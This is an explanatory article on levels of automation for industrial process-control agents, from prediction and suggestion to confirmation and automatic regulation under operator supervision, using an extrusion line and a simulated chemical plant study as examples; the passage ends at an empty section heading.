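# Levels of automation for process-control agents: from advising the operator to automatic regulation under human supervision

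## Control loops, operators and the four levels of an agent

A process-control agent is software that reads data from an industrial plant and predicts, proposes or makes adjustments to the process while it runs. Refineries, paper mills and plastics factories have had automatic controls for generations, but a person called the operator still runs the process during each shift, either at the machine or in a control room. An agent's level of automation describes which parts of a task the agent does and which the operator does. At a low level, the agent only calculates what the operator's settings would produce, while at a high level it changes the settings itself and the operator supervises.

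Agents of this kind sit on top of older equipment that does most of the moment-to-moment work.

### A feedback loop

Suppose, for example, that a tank of liquid has to stay at 80 °C. Steam heats it through a coil, and a valve controls the steam flow. Under manual control, a person reads the thermometer now and then and opens or closes the valve slightly. Stevenson's handbook article *Control Principles* contrasts this with automatic control, in which equipment measures and adjusts continuously.

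The automatic version is a feedback loop. A sensor sends the measured temperature to a controller. The controller has a setpoint, the temperature it has to maintain, here 80 °C. It subtracts the measured value from the setpoint to get the error, moves the valve to reduce that error, and repeats with the next measurement, often within a second.

The commonest rule for moving the valve is proportional-integral control:

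u = u₀ + Kₚ·e + Kᵢ·∫e dt

Here u is the valve opening in percent, u₀ is the opening that normally suffices, e is the error in degrees, and Kₚ and Kᵢ are constants that an engineer tunes. Suppose a 40% opening normally holds the tank at 80 °C and Kₚ is 5 percentage points per degree. If the tank drops to 76 °C, the proportional term immediately opens the valve another 20 percentage points.

Now suppose that colder liquid keeps flowing in, so that holding 80 °C takes a 50% opening. The proportional term cannot hold that opening alone, because it keeps the valve open beyond 40% only while some error remains. The temperature would settle a little under 2 °C too low. The integral term removes this remaining error by adding up the error over time. It keeps growing while the tank is too cold and settles only when the error is zero, by which time it supplies the extra ten percentage points by itself.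 Constants that are too small make the loop sluggish, and constants that are too large make the temperature swing. Many controllers add a third term for the error's rate of change, which gives the abbreviation PID.

The choice of 80 °C as the setpoint is a judgement about the product, made outside the loop.

### Who sets the setpoint

Instrumentation Tools, a website on industrial instruments, lists three operating modes for a controller that can work under a supervising computer:

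- **Manual.** The operator sets the valve opening and the controller takes no action of its own.
- **Automatic with a local setpoint.** The controller moves the valve, and the operator enters the setpoint at the controller.
- **Automatic with a remote setpoint.** The controller still moves the valve, but a computer sends it the setpoint.

The site's example of the third mode is a furnace for heat-treating metal. The metal has to warm up at a certain rate and then stay at a constant temperature for a set time, so the setpoint changes during the cycle. A computer sends the changing values so that the operator doesn't have to enter them repeatedly.

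"Automatic" therefore has two easily confused meanings. A controller in automatic mode keeps a process variable at a given setpoint, while an agent at the automatic level also chooses the setpoint. A plant can run all its loops in automatic mode while the operator still picks each setpoint by hand.

### The layers of plant control

Together, the loops form the regulatory layer, which engineers build along with the plant. In a large refinery, this layer handles several thousand input and output signals. Its controllers usually belong to a distributed control system, a network of separate processors, so that the failure of one processor affects only a section of the plant.

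The next layer up is the supervisory layer, which companies tend to add later and piece by piece. Its best-known technique is model predictive control. A single loop controls one measured quantity, but in many processes one adjustment affects several. A model predictive controller contains a mathematical model of these cross-effects. It calculates a series of adjustments that should keep all the quantities within their limits over the coming minutes or hours, makes the first one, measures again and recalculates. The standard version assumes that effects are linear, so that doubling an adjustment doubles its effect anywhere in the operating range. Optimisation programs above this layer calculate, every hour or every day, which operating targets would be most profitable.

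Computers in the supervisory layer are often less robust than the controllers beneath them, so plants use these computers for work that is valuable but not critical. In a sound design, the loops keep running at their last setpoints if the supervisory computer stops.

The safety instrumented system is physically and administratively separate from all these layers. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. On the heated tank, it might consist of a second thermometer and a second valve, which shut off the steam at 95 °C whatever the controller, the operator or the agent is doing.

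A process-control agent belongs in the supervisory layer. It reads the measurements that the regulatory layer already collects and outputs setpoints or other machine settings. It does not replace the PID loops, and it should not be able to switch off the safety instrumented system.

### What the operator does during a shift

In a control room, operators watch trends on screens, respond to alarms, change setpoints, and put a loop into manual when a sensor or valve misbehaves. The work on a factory floor is more physical. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) describes operators who inspect the product, judge what is wrong with it, and work out which machine settings to change. Cameras can do some of the inspection, but they can't detect flaws beneath the surface that only a laboratory test would find. Choosing better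 settings to correct a flaw still depends largely on experience.

When operators cannot fix a fault, they ask the colleague on the next line, then the team leader, then a process engineer. Operators with ten or more years of experience seldom need to ask, but newcomers often do. When experienced people retire, the plant can lose their knowledge.

Some operators run a single line and others run several. Heider (2024), in *Towards Self-Explaining Assistance Systems in Tomorrow's Factories*, expects running several to become more common as plants employ fewer people. He says that learning a complex process takes months to years, and warns that someone in charge of several machines can be overwhelmed as soon as multiple problems arise.

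### The extrusion line at REHAU

Heider and his co-authors developed their proposal with REHAU, a plastics manufacturer that planned to pilot an assistance system at a German plant. The plant makes edge bands, the plastic strips that cover the cut edges of furniture boards.

The line begins with an extruder, which melts plastic granulate and forces the hot, half-fluid mass through an opening that shapes it into a strip. The strip must have the right dimensions, but measuring them directly would take complicated and very accurate laser scans, so operators watch the pressure in the extruder instead. If the pressure is within the right range for the material, size and shape, the dimensions will be good enough.

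Eight adjustable parameters regulate that pressure, and further sensors measure mainly the temperatures in different sections of the extruder. According to Heider and colleagues, the relation between the eight parameters and the pressure is highly non-linear. The effect of a small change to one parameter therefore depends on its current value. With eight parameters and only one target, many combinations will usually give an acceptable pressure, and an operator facing a bad strip has to find one of them.

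An agent could learn this relation from past production data, including the operators' settings, the product, the sensor readings and the result. Predicting the pressure from the settings is then a regression problem, which means estimating a number from other numbers. Pressure was chosen as the target largely because the readings needed to predict it are comparatively easy to obtain.

### Four levels for one agent

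Heider and colleagues describe four levels at which such an agent could work. Suppose the extruder's pressure has fallen below the acceptable range.

1. **Prediction level.** The operator chooses new settings and the agent predicts the resulting quality. The operator can try out an idea before touching the machine, but the idea has to be the operator's own.
2. **Suggestion level.** The agent proposes several possible settings, each with its predicted quality. The operator chooses one and applies it.
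3. **Confirmation level.** The agent prepares one setting and asks the operator to confirm it. The operator no longer compares alternatives and can only accept or refuse.
4. **Automatic level.** The agent regulates the parameters itself, for instance when an indicator of product quality or process stability drops. The operator supervises.

The same predictive model can serve all four levels. At the prediction level, the agent uses it to predict quality from the settings. From the suggestion level upwards, the agent must also search the possible settings for ones with a good predicted result. This demands more of the model, because the search may well lead to combinations that operators have rarely tried and for which there is little data.

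In terms of controller modes, the first two levels work with local setpoints, since the operator enters every value. The automatic level needs remote setpoints. At the confirmation level the agent supplies the value and the operator releases it. (The paper's wording is that the agent sets the parameters and prompts for confirmation. The natural reading is that nothing changes on the machine until the operator agrees.)

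Heider notes, however, that on almost all industrial machines some settings must be adjusted in the hardware. For those, even an agent at the automatic level can only tell the operator what to adjust.

### The claim about the operator's role

Heider and colleagues write that the higher of the four levels reduce the mental load of coming up with possible solutions. The operator's role shifts to carrying out physical adjustments and tasks, while the operator keeps supervisory responsibility.

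The paper does not define mental load. The term usually means the demand that a task makes on a person's attention, memory and judgement. The standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also pick from each pair of scales the one that contributed more to the load. These choices determine how much each rating counts towards a single overall score.

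Situation awareness, which is distinct from mental load, means knowing the present state of the process, what that state implies and where the process is heading. An operator with good awareness would know that the extruder's pressure is falling, that the new batch of granulate is the likely cause, and that the strip will be out of tolerance in ten minutes. Someone can have a light load and poor awareness, just as a passenger who has often travelled a road may be unable to give directions.

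The claim concerns only the load of devising solutions, which is part of the operator's total load. Supervision adds other work, because the operator has to notice when the agent is wrong and may have to do so on several lines at once. The agent may also reduce the operator's awareness of the process. Someone who has to find a new setting must first think about what the extruder is doing, and an agent that finds the setting removes that occasion for thinking. Experiments would be needed to show whether the relief outweighs these effects, and Heider and colleagues ran none on this question.

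They could not have measured it at REHAU either, because the agent did not exist. They call it "envisioned" and interviewed staff about it before its design was final. Their account of the operator's new role is therefore a design expectation, though a plausible one. *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, repeats the four levels and the claim almost unchanged.

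Work since then has gone mainly into the predictive model. *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, Heider's doctoral thesis (2025), reports preliminary tests in which a new rule-learning method found meaningful relationships in the plant's data. Later that year, *How to Design an LCS to Create Explainable AI Models* (Heider, 2025) reported that the method had beaten a wide selection of common alternatives on both prediction error and model size, and that the people concerned at the factory largely confirmed that the models' clarity increased their trust. These results bring the prediction level closer, but they concern a trained model and its reception, not an agent adjusting a running line, so the claim about the operator's role has no more support than it had in 2022.

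Some narrower functions are already on the market. The trade-press report *Reifenhäuser debuts new lines, chatbot at K 2025* (Plastics Machinery & Manufacturing) describes an assistant from the extrusion-equipment maker that automatically sets all recipe parameters when a line restarts after a changeover or cleaning stop. Reifenhäuser also offers a chatbot that uses live production data to help inexperienced operators with complicated tasks.

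## Describing the level at which an agent runs

Two people who know a machine well can still put it at different levels of automation. In *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community*, Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues (2026) surveyed particle-accelerator laboratories using a scale from 0 to 5, and two of the machines had two respondents each. The respondents rated each machine as it was, as it would be after planned upgrades, and as they expected it to be in about ten years. The two ratings differed by one level in four of the six comparisons. Two machines are a tiny sample, and some of the disagreement was about the future, but one level is a large difference on this scale. At level 2 operators start the tuning routines, while at level 3 the machine maintains its own performance under stable conditions.

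The four levels of the extruder agent allow the same disagreement. Suppose the agent displays a single recommended setting and the operator types it in. Some people would call this the confirmation level because the agent recommends only one setting, while others would call it the suggestion level because the operator types it in. Each group is right about one part of the task, so a good description has to describe each part separately.

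### Four functions

Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who study how people work with automated systems, split a control task into four functions. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, define them as follows:

- **Monitoring:** scanning displays to perceive the state of the system.
- **Generating:** formulating options or strategies for reaching the goals.
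- **Selecting:** deciding on one option or strategy.
- **Implementing:** carrying out the chosen option.

Designers can assign each function to the person, the computer or both. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that designers had traditionally given each task to either the person or the machine, and that researchers had begun to discuss intermediate levels as a way of keeping the operator involved.

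Four functions with three possible assignments each give 81 combinations. Endsley and Kaber named ten of them, from Manual Control, where the person does everything, to Full Automation, where the computer does. Many of the other 71 make little sense, but some describe real agents, so writing down all four assignments is safer than looking for the nearest named level.

### A procedure for stating the level

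The following steps should bring two assessors to the same answer, or at least show them where they disagree.

1. Choose one task, narrow enough that a single person or program could do all of it. "Bring the extruder pressure back into range" is narrow enough. "Run the line" isn't.
2. List everything that might have to change. Mark each item as writable if the agent has a working connection through which it can change the value, and as manual if somebody has to do it at the machine.
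3. Assign each function to the operator, the agent or both, according to what happens in an ordinary case:
   - The agent takes part in monitoring if it reports a problem without being asked.
   - It takes part in generating if it can produce a setting that the operator has not thought of.
   - Selecting belongs to whoever reduces the options to one. If the agent does this and the operator can refuse, write "both".
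   - Implementing belongs to whoever changes the value. An operator who clicks "confirm" permits the change, but the agent carries it out.
4. Record what the agent does if the operator fails to respond, and whether the operator learns of a change before it happens, afterwards or only on request.
5. Record the conditions: the products, the permitted ranges, the states of the machine and the version of the agent. If any of these changes, somebody has to check the description again.
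6. Have two people do steps 2 to 5 separately, using the same recorded adjustments, and compare the results. The control system's log of who changed which value, and when, will settle many differences. If it doesn't, the task is probably too broad and needs splitting.

### The extrusion line, function by function

The procedure gives this table for the task of correcting the extruder pressure. Implementing has two columns because an agent cannot do the manual part at any level.

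| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing: writable parameters | Implementing: manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Suggestion | Operator or both | Both | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Confirmation | Operator or both | Agent | Both | Agent, after confirmation | Operator |
| Automatic | Both | Agent | Agent | Agent | Operator |

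The agent starts to take over generating possible settings at the suggestion level, where it proposes settings but the operator can still enter a different one. It takes over both selecting and implementing at the confirmation level. Moving to the automatic level transfers no further manual work, but the agent no longer needs the operator's consent and can decide when to act.

The operator's work changes most between suggestion and confirmation, because the operator no longer compares options or enters values. Going from confirmation to automatic causes the largest increase in the plant's exposure to a bad decision by the agent, since a wrong setting can then reach the machine before anyone has looked at it.

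Monitoring is uncertain in the middle rows because Heider and colleagues specify it only for the automatic level. An agent at the suggestion level could wait for the operator's question, or it could monitor the pressure and alert the operator unprompted. An operator who relies on those alerts may miss a fault if the plant switches to an agent that only answers questions, even though both agents are labelled as suggestion level.

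The agent does not appear in the first row because the four functions have no column for evaluating options, the step between generating and selecting them. The agent's prediction helps the operator with that step, so a description of this level needs an extra line saying that the agent predicts the result.

Two of the four levels have a near equivalent among Endsley and Kaber's ten. The automatic level matches Supervisory Control if every parameter is writable. The confirmation level is close to Blended Decision Making, in which the person also helps to generate options. The suggestion level has no match, because in all of Endsley and Kaber's levels where the computer generates options, it also helps to implement them.

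#### Parameters that the agent cannot write

Suppose the agent can write six of the extruder's eight parameters and someone has to set the other two at the machine. At the automatic level, the agent calculates a good combination of all eight, writes its six values at once and displays the other two for the operator.

Until the operator changes the last two values, the extruder runs on six new values and two old ones, a combination the agent never recommended. Because the process is non-linear, having most of the values right does not guarantee that the pressure will be nearly right, and it could even move further out of range.

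An engineer can avoid this in two ways. The agent can hold back its six values until the operator reports having set the other two, but then it no longer acts by itself. Or it can treat the two manual parameters as fixed and search only for better values of the other six. That keeps the operation fully automatic but leaves fewer combinations to choose from, and sometimes none may be good enough. The description should state which method the agent uses.

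Manual work also includes jobs that don't involve setting a parameter, such as replacing a bad batch of granulate. Even a perfect setting may not help if the operator has to do one of these jobs first.

#### Different levels on one line

The level may also differ from machine to machine. Heider and colleagues expect agents to reach higher levels earlier on parts of a line that are less sensitive to damage and on machines that have long had well-calibrated sensors. On a newly digitised machine, engineers may not know which sensors are missing.

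"The level of the assistance system" would have no clear meaning at REHAU, because the agent is only one component of that system. Another component already automates some of the line's configuration without machine learning, and a third is a web tool in which operators look up a defect and find the usual remedies.

### The ten-step scale and the four stages

The best-known scale is older and was not made for factories. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the ten steps are roughly these:

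1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the choice to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
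10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The suggestion level corresponds to step 3 and the confirmation level to step 5. The agent that gives a single recommendation for the operator to type in is at step 4, which has no equivalent on the four-level scale. The prediction level falls under step 1, the same step as having no agent, because the steps cover only help with choosing an action.

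The ten steps are most useful for distinguishing the higher levels of automation. If the operator is away from the screen, the agent makes no change at step 5 but goes ahead with it at step 6. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told. An agent at any of them could be described as "automatic with the operator supervising", though at step 9 the operator would have trouble supervising anything. The procedure above therefore records whether the agent goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond, and when it reports a change.

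Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level, giving a profile of four values. The prediction level fits in the analysis stage, since predicting the pressure from the settings is analysis, but generating and selecting both fall within the decision stage. Moving from several suggestions to one prepared setting therefore changes only the level within that stage, whereas Endsley and Kaber's functions show exactly what the operator has given up. For an agent that proposes settings, the best description uses the four functions and adds a line for analysis.

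### Scales for whole plants and for AI agents

Companies and researchers also assign levels to things much larger than one task. In *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, Wiese adapts the levels of self-driving cars to industrial plants for ABB, a maker of automation equipment. In his account, most plants run at level 2: operators sit in the control room, observe production and step in when an alarm sounds. At level 3, a handful of service staff keep a continuous plant running. This scale measures how much human attendance a plant needs. Wiese also distinguishes between a plant's operation, engineering and control, which can progress at different speeds.

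ARC Advisory Group, an industrial consultancy, has a maturity model that also runs from 0 to 5 and is based on how many kinds of situation the automation can handle. Level 2 is ordinary regulation at a setpoint. Level 3 adds conditional logic, such as pushing a half-filled bottle off the line before it gets a label. At level 4, the system might detect that a pump is about to fail and switch to a standby, though people still have to repair the first pump. ARC says that different units of one plant are likely to be at different levels.

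Both publishers have something to sell. Wiese's article recommends ABB's own platform, and ARC offers to assess a company's progress. That does not make the scales wrong, but both present the highest level as the goal and operator supervision as something a plant should eventually do without.

Reimann and colleagues' scale for accelerators measures how much of a facility's routine operation runs without staff. Their September 2025 survey drew 29 complete responses. In it, about a third of the machines were at level 1, where software assists the operators but automates little, and only the Large Hadron Collider was at level 4.

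A process-control agent at the automatic level could leave all these scores unchanged. If it takes over control of the extruder pressure, the plant keeps the same staff and most other tasks stay the same.

Two further scales cover software agents. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank industrial agents built on large language models at five levels: tool assistance, task execution, scenario expertise, autonomy across several processes, and self-improvement. The levels measure the breadth and difficulty of what an agent can accomplish. An agent that regulates one pressure within fixed limits would be at level 2, even if it made every adjustment without an operator. One that plans maintenance for a complex machine could be at level 3 while still needing a human to confirm each important decision.

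In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user, and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy on this scale.

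The roles do not fit a control room well, though. "Operator" is the lowest level, at which the user directs all the work, but in a plant it is a job title at every level of automation. Needing approval before any action is a feature of level 1, so an agent that asks for confirmation of each setting does not match level 4, even though the user at that level is called an approver. Level 4 agents ask only about obstacles and consequential actions. At level 5 the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. A supervised process-control agent falls short of that, because its operator can take back direct control, an ability that Feng and colleagues associate with level 2.

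What the scales call "level 3" shows how little the number tells anyone by itself.

| Scale | What rises with the number | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heider and colleagues | The agent's share in adjusting a process | The agent prepares one setting and the operator confirms it |
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer's authority over a decision | The computer narrows the choice to a few |
| Kaber and Endsley | The computer's share of four functions | The person generates and selects, and the computer implements |
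| Wiese | A plant's independence from its staff | A few service staff keep continuous production going |
| ARC Advisory Group | The situations that automation can handle | Regulation with conditional logic |
| Reimann and colleagues | The share of routine operation without staff | The accelerator maintains its performance in stable conditions |
| Ren and colleagues | The breadth and difficulty of the agent's tasks | The agent handles a whole scenario, such as fault diagnosis |
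| Feng and colleagues | The agent's independence from its user | The agent does most of the work and consults the user |

Even an ordinary control loop has no agreed level, since Wiese puts it at level 1 and ARC at level 2. Accelerator laboratories also assign levels differently. Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, use a scale from 0 to 4 that the US standards institute NIST published for unmanned systems. They put scripts that tune the machine towards specified target values at level 1. Reimann and colleagues introduce autotuning at level 2.

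The scales measure different things, so a level on one cannot be converted by formula into a level on another. Anyone who compares two products by level should first fill in the function table for both.

### The dispute over whether levels help design

All these uses of levels are descriptive. Human-factors researchers have also hoped that designers could use a level to predict its effects on performance, mental load and situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning (2017), in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, argue that this has failed. They were replying to a position paper by Kaber in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* (2018).

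Jamieson and Skraaning first question the evidence. A well-known review by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 studies on the effects of more automation, but only four included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators to those four and listed how strongly the degree of automation correlated with each outcome. Twelve of the fifteen correlations were zero. They accept that levels of automation may predict results for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but see hardly any support for applying this to complex work.

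The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the method ranks two conditions differently only if the difference between them is statistically significant, and studies with few participants often miss real effects. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method. Still, anyone who wants to use the predictions in a control room has to show that they hold there, and these studies don't show that.

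A second argument against rigid levels of automation comes from practice. Several airlines began with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots and later dropped them. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which cannot be ranked on a single scale from less to more automation. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings on the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber. At a workshop in 2014, the group's speaker asked whether anybody found the concept of levels useful, and nobody did.

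Jamieson and Skraaning report the same difficulty in process plants, where protections, controllers, scripts and other programs work together. They call placing such a mixture on a single scale of levels "a speculative endeavour". They add that levels leave out questions that designers of highly automated nuclear plants had to answer, such as whether the crew should deal with many small agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the agent.

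Kaber had already conceded much of this. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he acknowledged that experiments on levels give conflicting results, but defended the scales as handy and as the best that researchers could offer designers. He wanted to improve them by describing in more detail how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help, since 65 years of work have not shown the concept to be sound.

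After the special issue, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposed that designers use the classic scales at the concept stage, to find feasible ways of dividing the work between person and machine. For detailed design and testing, they would turn mainly to other methods, such as analysing how the person and the machine depend on each other in a joint activity. Limiting the scales in this way is reasonable, but it only partly answers Jamieson and Skraaning. They reject using the scales to project a system's outcomes, which Kaber still wants to do at the concept stage.

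Kaber summarizes Endsley's response as saying that levels are useful but cover too little. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she presents a model of how people oversee automation in which the level is one of several design choices, as is the quality of the interface. Two agents at the same level could then affect their operators quite differently, which might explain some of the conflicting results. However, a model with more variables needs more data, and the lack of data was one of Jamieson and Skraaning's complaints.

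Other contributors to the special issue were divided. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that researchers can address some of the concerns by simplifying the theory in places and elaborating it in others. According to Kaber's summary, Cummings sees no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

An assessor needs the levels to classify an agent, which is a modest use of them. Sheridan's book states that the 1978 paper was never meant to guide design. A function table for one task does not predict the operator's mental load, but it can describe a mixture of programs without forcing them onto a single scale of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that dividing the scales by stage or function could produce descriptions of unique cases with no general lessons. That would be a serious loss for a theory, but a description of one extrusion line is enough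 to start with for someone who has to approve an agent on that line, provided nobody treats it as evidence that the chosen level is a good one.

### What a one-number label hides

Two suppliers could each correctly describe their extruder agent as running "at the confirmation level" even if the agents behave differently. One agent might monitor the pressure, display its prepared setting with the predicted result, and discard the setting if the operator does not answer within two minutes. The other might wait until the operator asks for help, display no prediction, and keep its prompt open until somebody clicks on it. With the second agent, an operator who returns after half an hour could confirm a setting that the agent calculated for a different state of the machine.

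A label also records only the usual division of work. Naikar, another contributor to the special issue, objected that levels describe who does what and leave out who *can* do what. It matters whether the operator on duty could still find a good setting if the agent stopped, but the label is the same either way. The label also doesn't identify who is responsible for the result, a criticism that Kaber's position paper itself mentions, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

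For the first supplier's agent, a usable description would fit on half a page:

- **Task:** bring the extruder pressure back into range during steady production of approved edge-band products. Start-up and changeovers are excluded.
- **Monitoring:** both. The agent reports a pressure outside the range.
- **Analysis:** the agent predicts the pressure for its prepared setting.
- **Generating:** agent.
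- **Selecting:** both. The agent prepares one setting, and the operator can accept or refuse it.
- **Implementing:** the agent writes six parameters after confirmation. It treats the other two as fixed, and the operator does all manual work.
- **No response:** the agent discards the setting after two minutes and changes nothing.
- **Without the agent:** the operator chooses and enters the settings.
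- **Valid for:** the installed version of the agent, with the present sensors and permitted ranges.

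## Levels at which the operator still decides

At the prediction, suggestion and confirmation levels, a new setting should reach the machine only after the operator agrees to it. This protects the plant only if the operator examines the setting first. Whether the operator does so depends on what the agent displays, how often it prompts the operator, and how much time the operator has.

### The prediction level

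At this level the extruder agent is a calculator. The operator enters values for the eight parameters, the agent adds the current sensor readings and the product data, and a trained model returns the pressure to expect:

p̂ = f(x, s)

The model predicts the pressure from the operator's settings, the readings and the product data. Suppose the acceptable range is 175 to 190 bar. A prediction of 182 bar is reassuring if the model is usually within 3 bar of the true value, but almost useless if it is usually within 15. The screen therefore has to show the usual error and the acceptable range beside the prediction.

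That error varies across the operating range. Heider and colleagues proposed a learning classifier system, which is a model made of if-then rules. One rule might apply when a heating zone is between 180 and 195 °C and the screw turns at 40 to 55 revolutions a minute, and estimate the pressure with its own simple formula. Each rule also has a record of its past errors, which the agent can use to warn the operator that a particular prediction is poor, even if the model is good on average. The agent can also list the past production runs that shaped the rule.

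A model with a low error on past data can still give bad advice, because operators chose the recorded settings in response to conditions that may also affect the outcome. Suppose they turn up a heating zone whenever the granulate is damp, and damp granulate lowers the pressure. High temperatures will then coincide with low pressures in the data, and the model could predict that raising the temperature lowers the pressure even if heating alone does not. At REHAU, the head of the data lab wanted process engineers to join the work early to catch such correlations.

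The operator tries out some values, enters the chosen ones at the machine and watches the real pressure. To detect misuse, an engineer needs two logs with matching clocks, one of the questions put to the agent and one of the changes made on the machine. Some patterns deserve a closer look:

- The operator asks again and again with tiny changes until the prediction just enters the range, then applies that setting. Every extra try is another chance for the model to be wrong in the convenient direction, so settings found this way tend to disappoint.
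- The operator applies values that differ from the ones the agent evaluated.
- The operator relies on a prediction from half an hour ago, when the readings were different.

A change without any question beforehand is not misuse. Nobody has to consult a calculator.

### The suggestion level

The agent now uses the same model to search for settings. One way to do this is to look for the x that minimises

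|f(x, s) − p*| + λ·c(x)

within the permitted limits. Here p* is the target pressure, c(x) measures how far the new settings are from the present ones, and λ determines how strongly the agent prefers small changes. The agent should keep several good results that differ clearly from one another, since three nearly identical suggestions would give the operator no real choice.

A search may test thousands of combinations, so it is far more likely than a person to pick a setting that looks better than it is because of model error. The designer can counter this by penalizing settings where the expected error is large.

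For each suggestion, the screen should list the parameters that would change, with old and new values, the predicted pressure and its usual error, and any work needed at the machine. The operator compares the suggestions, chooses one and enters it. The log might show that an operator always takes the first suggestion, even after the engineers have shuffled the order. It might also show that an operator entered only five of the eight values. A later comparison of "suggested" and "achieved" pressure would then wrongly attribute any difference to the model.

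### What REHAU's staff wanted to see

Heider and colleagues interviewed REHAU staff about how much an agent should explain. They held a pilot interview with the director of the company's smart-factory department, with some of his staff present, and then four main interviews of about 45 minutes each. Interviewee A was a process engineer and supervisor in edge-band production, B was head of recycling and plant optimisation in the window branch, and C and D worked in the data lab. A and B had been operators, but none of the four was one at the time, so the study's evidence about operators' wishes is second-hand.

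A and B thought operators would want two or three sentences of text. B wanted the agent to give this text on request rather than with every prediction. Neither A nor B saw any use for graphs or dashboards at the machine, and all four ruled out formulae. A and D suggested pictures of the defects a poor setting could cause.

When several rules match a situation, the agent blends their predictions. The interviewees wanted few matching rules, at most four according to A, with most of the weight on three or four parameters. The pilot interview showed a strong preference for conditions made of simple intervals, like the temperature range in the example above. A and B thought operators would not study the conditions at all if they could be sure that the rule applied.

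An explanation within these limits, with invented figures, might read: "Pressure is low, mainly because zone 3 is too cool for this material. Raising zone 3 by 4 °C should give about 182 bar. Similar changes worked in 17 of 20 earlier cases." B considered such a success rate useful but not essential.

The director expected experienced operators to ignore the agent completely and solve problems from their own knowledge. B expected newcomers to welcome it, because they could consult it instead of disturbing a colleague. If both are right, the agent's main users will be the operators least able to recognise a bad suggestion, which is a serious problem for any plant that counts on the operator as a check. B also said that operators would accept suggestions as they are, as long as the predictions were correct.

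In *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024) tried out voice assistants and chatbots in factories over two years and gathered the views of 40 operators and managers. These assistants passed on knowledge between colleagues and did not optimise settings, so the study can't show whether operators would follow a suggested temperature. The participants saw potential to solve production problems faster, but the study also found concerns about workplace surveillance.

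Those concerns apply to the logs that an engineer would use to detect misuse. A record of how many seconds each operator spent on each suggestion helps engineers find a badly designed screen, but it could also be used against a slow worker. A plant that wants honest data should agree with its staff beforehand on who may see the record and for what purpose.

### An AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant

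Researchers in Turin and Dublin have tested AI suggestions on people running a simulated chemical plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the full design. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral candidates and professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, they operated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 different alarms. There were four equal groups:

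1. Alarms without priorities, and procedures on paper.
2. Alarms with colour-coded priorities, and procedures on paper.
3. Colour-coded alarms, and procedures on the screen.
4. The same as group 3, plus suggestions from an AI system.

Each participant faced three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to regulate the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third and hardest, a temperature controller failed, manual cooling did not work, and the participant had to stop the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

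#### How the adviser chose an action

The adviser used a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that experts build from their knowledge of the plant and its physical equations. It estimates how likely each possible fault is, given the readings, and calculates an expected utility for each action:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h)·P(h | readings)

The sum runs over the possible faults h, and U(a, h) is a score for taking action a when the fault is h. Suppose the diagram gives an 80% probability that only the controller has failed and 20% that the nitrogen supply has failed. Suppose also that manual control scores 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, while switching to the backup scores 4 and 9. Manual control then has an expected utility of 8.2 and the backup 5.0, so the adviser recommends manual control. If the probabilities are 50% each, the expected utilities are 5.5 and 6.5, so the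 adviser recommends the backup.

If the action needed an exact valve position, a second program, which had learned by trial and error in the simulator, supplied it. As a safeguard, the screen showed the exact value only if it fell within the interval that the influence diagram had calculated. Otherwise, the screen showed the interval alone.

The participant clicked to acknowledge the recommendation and then carried it out by hand. This puts the adviser between the suggestion and confirmation levels, because it offered a single proposal but changed nothing itself.

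#### Performance, workload and awareness

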